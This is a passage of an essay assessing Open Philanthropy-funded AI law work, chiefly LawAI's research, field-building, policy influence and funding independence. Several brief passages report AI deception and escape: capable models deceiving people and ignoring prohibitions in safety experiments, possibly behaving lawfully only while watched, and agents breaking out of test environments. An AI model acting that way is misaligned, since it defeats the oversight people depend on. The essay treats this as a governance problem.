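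Unjust laws raise a harder problem. According to LawAI, Winter told the European Parliament in July 2025 that law-following AI is democratically legitimate because laws express the collective will, and that agents would adapt when democratic processes changed the law. Neither reason applies in a dictatorship. Even in democracies, some bad laws have ended partly because officials declined to enforce them and citizens broke them. An agent that refuses illegal orders doesn't have to carry out every legal one, and its designers can still teach it to refuse cruel requests that the law permits. But it could not break an unjust law to help someone, which is a real drawback.

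The main published critique, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), concerns engineering. It accepts that the law could give AI agents duties without full personhood, as it already does for some other actors, but doubts that developers can make agents' obedience last. In safety experiments, capable models have deceived people and ignored explicit prohibitions, so an agent might obey the law during testing and break it when oversight weakens. This objection is more fundamental than the puzzles about vague statutes, because a legal duty to build law-following agents achieves little if nobody can tell whether an agent is only pretending to follow the law.

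The alternative is to hope that unsafe agents will fail in the market. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites an old prediction by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. Companies have since released agents without one, and people use them.

### Rules for an uncertain technology

LawAI's work on regulation addresses the more immediate difficulty of writing rules for systems whose abilities nobody can predict. One approach is to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Winter and three co-authors examined such limits in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Developers can estimate the amount of computation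 before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations. A threshold is therefore more useful for choosing which models to examine than for deciding which are safe.

LawAI also studies what US agencies may already do without a new statute. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial supply, to make companies report on their largest models. This avoided a vote in Congress, but it also meant that President Trump could revoke the order on his first day back in office.

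In 2026 LawAI gathered much of this thinking under the name "radical optionality". Governments may stifle useful technology if they regulate too early and lose control if they wait, so LawAI recommends that they invest now in the ability to act later. One of its reports, for example, considers how the US government could quickly bring in technical experts during an AI emergency. The proposal is attractive because people who disagree about AI risk can support much of it, but it is less helpful on the question that divides them, which is when a government should stop preparing and use its powers.

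Open Philanthropy's general support in 2023 could have paid for some of LawAI's early research on regulation, but no published grant names any of this work.

### States and treaties

In some of its work on international law, LawAI argues that states already have a legal duty to reduce existential risk. The most natural basis for this duty is the right to life, which human rights treaties require governments to protect against foreseeable threats. Even if a court accepted the duty, it would have to decide what a particular government should have done about a danger that experts dispute, and few international courts could enforce such a ruling.

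Chips for Peace, which O'Keefe proposed in 2024, relies on incentives instead. The United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that joined them, and use their control of the chip supply to stop others from undercutting the rules. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology. The plan depends on outsiders not being able to make competitive chips, so it would weaken as China's chip industry improved.

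Treaty-following AI extends O'Keefe's idea about agents to relations between states. Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed in December 2025 that governments could use AI agents designed to refuse actions that would breach a treaty. A state that did so would make its promise more credible, because its own systems would help carry out the treaty. But its rivals would need to know that the agents they had inspected were the ones it used, and few governments would open their military systems to such inspection.

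## Have the grants built a field, and is it independent of its funders?

Many more lawyers want to work on advanced AI than did in 2022, and a small academic field now exists, with its own workshops, fellowships and research agenda. Open Philanthropy's grants probably helped it grow, but nobody has measured by how much. Scholars in the field openly disagree about what the law should do, but they agree much more, both with each other and with their funders, about which AI problems lawyers should study.

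### Applications and hiring

In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project received 473 applications for 35 places at its first summer institute, a one-week course in Oxford. In 2025 LawAI received 6,089 applications for its research fellowships, compared with 638 in 2024. LawAI presents this as 9.5-fold growth, but the 2025 total seems to include a new winter fellowship. The summer fellowship alone drew 4,971 applications, which LawAI calls a 6.8-fold increase. That implies about 731 summer applications in 2024, more than the 638 LawAI reports for all its fellowships that year, and LawAI doesn't explain the mismatch. With either figure as the base, summer applications rose roughly seven- or eightfold.

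LPP found it much harder to hire experienced researchers than to attract students. In early 2022 it advertised three permanent senior posts and a visiting one, and received 79 applications, 38 of them from full, associate or assistant professors. It hired one person, Matthijs Maas. LPP said many of the other applicants were highly qualified but that most were still very new to its priorities.

LawAI has since got around this shortage partly by borrowing scholars from universities. Its 2025 report lists a dozen research affiliates, most of whom teach law, and three professors who are visiting or non-resident fellows. It is also trying to train professors. Its Law & AI Academic Fellowship, which took its first applications in 2026, offers $130,000 a year for two years to people who want to teach at American law schools. Fellows don't have to teach and can spend most of their time writing articles.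 The University of Alabama School of Law advertised a Law Visiting Professorship with a similar purpose, for a junior scholar to work on AI risk under Yonathan Arbel and prepare for a permanent teaching job.

### Where the trainees went

LawAI's most specific claim about its alumni is that two of its former research scholars started work at the European AI Office in 2025 and that three more people from its programmes had accepted jobs there for 2026. *Lauritz Morlock*, a page by the legal publisher Lexxion about a lawyer at the AI Office, offers partial outside support, since it mentions his earlier work for an unnamed institute on law and AI.

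Other alumni have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, AI companies, universities and think tanks. LawAI's *Summer Fellowship (US)* also lists the US Department of Commerce and LawAI itself. Two of the three alumni profiled in the 2025 report now work for LawAI. One of them, Alexandra Jumper, had already been a State Department lawyer and a clerk to two federal judges, so she would have had good options without the fellowship.

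A few early trainees and staff later started their own programmes, which is better evidence of a growing field than a list of employers. Cecil Abungu, who had been at LPP, organised the ILINA Fellowship in Nairobi. A junior scholar at ILINA later studied AI liability with Peter Salib of the University of Houston, with support from the Vista Institute.

### Vista and the Center for Law and AI Risk

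The Vista Institute runs courses and a workshop on AI law and policy, then sponsors some participants to do research, often as assistants to law professors. Granted AI's *Vista Institute AI Policy Fellowship for AI Governance and Policy Research*, a grant directory's copy of Vista's own description, lists seven fellows for autumn 2025. Two worked under Noam Kolt, building a test of how AI agents handle company law, including the rules on insider trading. Others worked with Salib, Gabriel Weil and Anat Lior. These four professors, who all hold positions at LawAI, supervised five of the seven fellows. Open Philanthropy's grant to Vista therefore also helps scholars at LawAI, including two whose work Open Philanthropy has funded directly.

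The Center for Law and AI Risk (CLAIR) began among professors. In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Eight of the scholars then published research questions on subjects from tort to tax (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, 2024). They announced CLAIR as a place for academics to discuss draft papers and exchange ideas. Silicon Flatirons lists Arbel as a co-director (*Yonathan Arbel*). Arbel and Salib have also spoken to students about the subject, for example in a Harvard Law School lunchtime talk that included career advice (*Law for Large-Scale AI Risk*, 2025).

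None of Open Philanthropy's published AI law grants went to CLAIR, and CLAIR's founders failed to get money for at least one plan from the first source they tried. Arbel, Salib and Kevin Frazier wanted to hold a symposium on AI safety at a leading law review. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety recommended a grant through Manifund, a platform on which selected people direct charitable funds, but a rush of year-end grants had used up the available money.

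Six of the eight scholars who wrote the research agenda now hold positions at LawAI, so LawAI, Vista and CLAIR are largely the same people. LawAI's events reach beyond this group. It held a two-day workshop on law-following AI in Cambridge in August 2025, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 32 authors. About 20 of them do not appear among LawAI's staff and affiliates or the former fellows it profiles or quotes.

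### How much of this did the grants cause?

Applications to LawAI would probably have risen after 2022 even if its programmes had stayed the same. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made AI a subject that law schools had to take seriously, and the EU's AI Act then created work for lawyers who could interpret it.

Legal scholarship on AI was also growing before ChatGPT and outside this circle. Matthew Sag of Emory and Charlotte Tschider of Loyola Chicago founded an annual meeting for it in early 2022, according to the *Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* page on Sag's website. Neither is among Open Philanthropy's published AI law grantees. Frazier, now a LawAI affiliate, has attended, so the two groups overlap, and no single funder can take credit for the field.

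Adding up each programme's alumni would exaggerate the total, because two organisations can fairly count the same person. Joel Christoph, who studied AI liability with Weil as a Vista fellow, also seems to be the winter fellow in LawAI's *Joel Christoph*.

LawAI has thousands of applicants, so it must reject many who are almost as good as those it accepts. It could learn much more about its own effect by following both groups for several years and comparing how many work on AI law. For now, the alumni list shows that LawAI picks people who do well, but not how many of their careers it changed.

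### Influence on the European code of practice

Christoph Winter's advice to the European AI Office is LawAI's strongest claim to have influenced policy. LawAI describes his role in the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice as "unique", and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. *Dr Christoph Winter*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, also calls him an adviser to the AI Office. This supports the claim that he had the role, though people often supply such biographies themselves.

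His effect on the text is harder to establish. The European Commission presents the code as three separately authored chapters. Winter isn't among the nine chairs and vice-chairs listed on the title page of the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to the AI Office's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs and vice-chairs drafted the code, while the AI Office gave organisational support and legal advice. Winter could well have contributed to that advice. But the drafters had received 427 submissions in an opening consultation and another 354 on their first draft, so an outsider can't trace any particular clause to him.

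Winter has also lobbied for the AI Office. In *Christoph Winter’s remarks to the European Parliament on AI Agents and Democracy*, he said the office operated on less than the €190 million pay package that Meta had reportedly offered one researcher. The argument is reasonable, but Winter had advised the agency and his institute was sending it recruits.

### Influence on American policy

In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. LawAI argued that the moratorium might violate the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of bills that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. It also analysed the link between the moratorium and federal broadband grants. LawAI says that it briefed congressional staff, that its memos circulated widely and that it became a "go-to advisor" on the subject.

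The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. LawAI doesn't claim to have decided the vote. Its analysis may have given some senators or their staff better arguments, but a vote that lopsided had many causes, including opposition to the moratorium from state officials of both parties.

LawAI was just as visible in a dispute that had the opposite outcome. When a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked in November, LawAI questioned the legal basis for the order's planned lawsuits against states and for withholding federal grants from them. Its staff discussed the order with CNN, the *Financial Times* and other outlets. President Trump signed an order the following month. Press attention is evidence of expertise and good timing, but only weak evidence of influence.

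LawAI also sent comments to a California working group on advanced AI in April 2025 and says it was satisfied with the group's final report. The group may have taken LawAI's advice, or the two may simply have agreed. Founders Pledge credits LawAI with valuable guidance to national and international policymakers, but it also recommends LawAI to donors, and its endorsement doesn't name any law that LawAI changed.

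Other institutions consider LawAI worth hearing. In August 2026 it held an event in Washington with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a large think tank, on AI agents that had broken out of test environments (LawAI (2026)). A member of Congress gave the main speech. LawAI clearly has access to policymakers, but it is much harder for outsiders to confirm what it achieves with that access.

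### Donors and independence

The first concern is money. LPP depended mainly on a few large funders from effective altruism. LawAI now says a "diverse group" of organisations and individuals supports it, but doesn't name them. A single payment from an unknown donor made up nearly half of its donations up to 2024, which makes having several funders less reassuring. Open Philanthropy's known share is too small to give it much control. The unknown donor would have more leverage, and the public can't judge that donor's interests.

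LawAI's best case for its independence is the promises it makes to its academic fellows. It says that it will not let outside funders direct or veto fellows' research or influence who gets a place. Fellows choose their own questions and conclusions, publish without LawAI's approval, and may criticise LawAI and its donors. The one exception LawAI discloses is that some of its employees have donated to it and may have a say in hiring. These are strong terms, and stronger than a general statement of independence. They don't remove every pressure, since a fellow who needs a third year can have one only if LawAI has the money.

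LawAI also advises some corporate clients. Fellows can refuse to take part, but readers of LawAI's other work have good reason to want to know who those clients are.

### Overlapping posts

People in this field often hold several positions at once. In 2022, two of LPP's five directors, Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI while LPP was turning towards the regulation of companies like OpenAI. Neither is on LawAI's board now, though O'Keefe directs its research. Weil is a LawAI fellow. He joined the Center for AI Policy's board in January 2025 while also serving on the board of PIBBSS, a research organisation, according to the Center's *Gabriel Weil*. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member who investigated Open Philanthropy's grant to UCLA, has since spoken to LawAI's fellows and at its August 2026 event.

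Some overlap is unavoidable when few people know a subject, and those involved list these positions openly. LawAI's recent policy advice also doesn't seem intended to protect AI companies. In LawAI's account of the August event, Mackenzie Arnold, who leads its US team, said that voluntary reports from the companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate serious incidents. The greater risk is that people who share boards, employers and funders stop hearing from anyone who thinks they have chosen the wrong problem.

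### Press criticism

Journalists have made a version of this complaint about Open Philanthropy. Sumability's *Silicon Valley Billionaires Fund AI Fellows in Government to Influence Policy* summarises what appears to be a 2023 investigation by Politico. Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and critics said it favoured speculative future dangers over present harms and had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Ethics experts objected to the fellows helping to draft legislation. Supporters replied that the fellows provided technical knowledge the government lacked.

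The summary names two think tanks, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but not LawAI or LPP. The criticism is still relevant to LawAI, because LawAI drafts model laws and briefs legislative staff. The defence is relevant too, because few legislators employ anyone who knows both AI and the Byrd Rule.

A newer worry is that wealth from AI companies will fund the people who scrutinise them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan's example of an organisation that scrutinises these companies is Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee that helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. If some of that money reaches AI law, scholars who argue for heavy liability could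 have donors whose wealth would shrink if courts or legislatures imposed it.

### Disagreement, and its limits

The usual reply to suspicions about funders is that the scholars disagree with one another, and they do. Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan want different liability rules. Henry Thompson, an economist, used a LawAI fellowship to argue that AI agents with bad goals might still behave normally if budgets and government sanctions constrained them, a less alarming view than many AI safety researchers hold. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, lists LawAI's Charlie Bullock as a contributor, and he has suggested that Congress override narrow categories of state AI law in exchange for real federal rules. The law-following AI workshop didn't try to reach a consensus, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) discusses the danger of "perfect enforcement"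 by machines.

These disagreements are about remedies. A funder can leave scholars free to reach any conclusion and still shape a field by choosing people who already care about the problem it prioritises. LPP's 2022 summer institute may be an example. LPP designed the course for people with little exposure to its ideas, but of the 402 applicants who were new or almost new to longtermism, only 14 (about 3.5%) attended. Of the other 71 applicants, who knew more about longtermism, 21 (about 30%) attended. They may have been better candidates in other ways, but the gap is large.

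LawAI no longer recruits for longtermism, but it still selects for a related belief of its own, that AI will change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It asks whether applicants for its academic fellowship have research interests suited to changes of that size. A scholar who thinks AI is an ordinary technology with ordinary problems, such as biased hiring software, would have a harder time getting in. But the fellowship welcomes both conservative legal thought and critical legal studies, and CLAIR's founders defined AI safety to include threats to individual autonomy and the environment. Their agenda includes the question of how regulators can avoid capture by the industry they oversee.

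### The precedent of law and economics

A donor-backed movement has succeeded in American law before. From the 1970s the John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative funder, helped spread law and economics, an approach in which scholars judge legal rules largely by their economic effects. The foundation paid for programmes at leading law schools and helped fund the legal scholar Henry Manne's economics course for federal judges.

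Almost half of federal judges attended Manne's course, which lasted about two weeks. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu measured its effects in *Ideas Have Consequences* by comparing judges' decisions before and after attendance. They used all published opinions of the federal appeals courts and about a million criminal sentences from the trial courts. Appeals courts assign cases largely at random, so a change in a judge's rulings is unlikely to reflect a change in the cases. After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulators more often, gave more conservative verdicts in economic cases and imposed longer criminal sentences. The lecturers included the liberal economist Paul Samuelson, so a varied list of speakers doesn't guarantee a neutral effect.

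Open Philanthropy knew this history. In 2017, the year of the UCLA grant, it published Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, whose examples include the conservative legal movement. Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious ways to build an academic field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships, have often worked. Open Philanthropy's AI law grants have paid for much the same things, though that doesn't prove it copied Olin.

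Nobody has yet done a study like Ash, Chen and Naidu's for AI law, and the field may be too young for one. Law and economics survived the closure of one of its funders, the Olin Foundation, in 2005 because law schools had made it part of their permanent teaching. AI law hasn't faced a similar loss. If today's AI donors left, professors such as Arbel and Salib would still have their university posts, but LawAI would have to find new donors or let most of its staff go.
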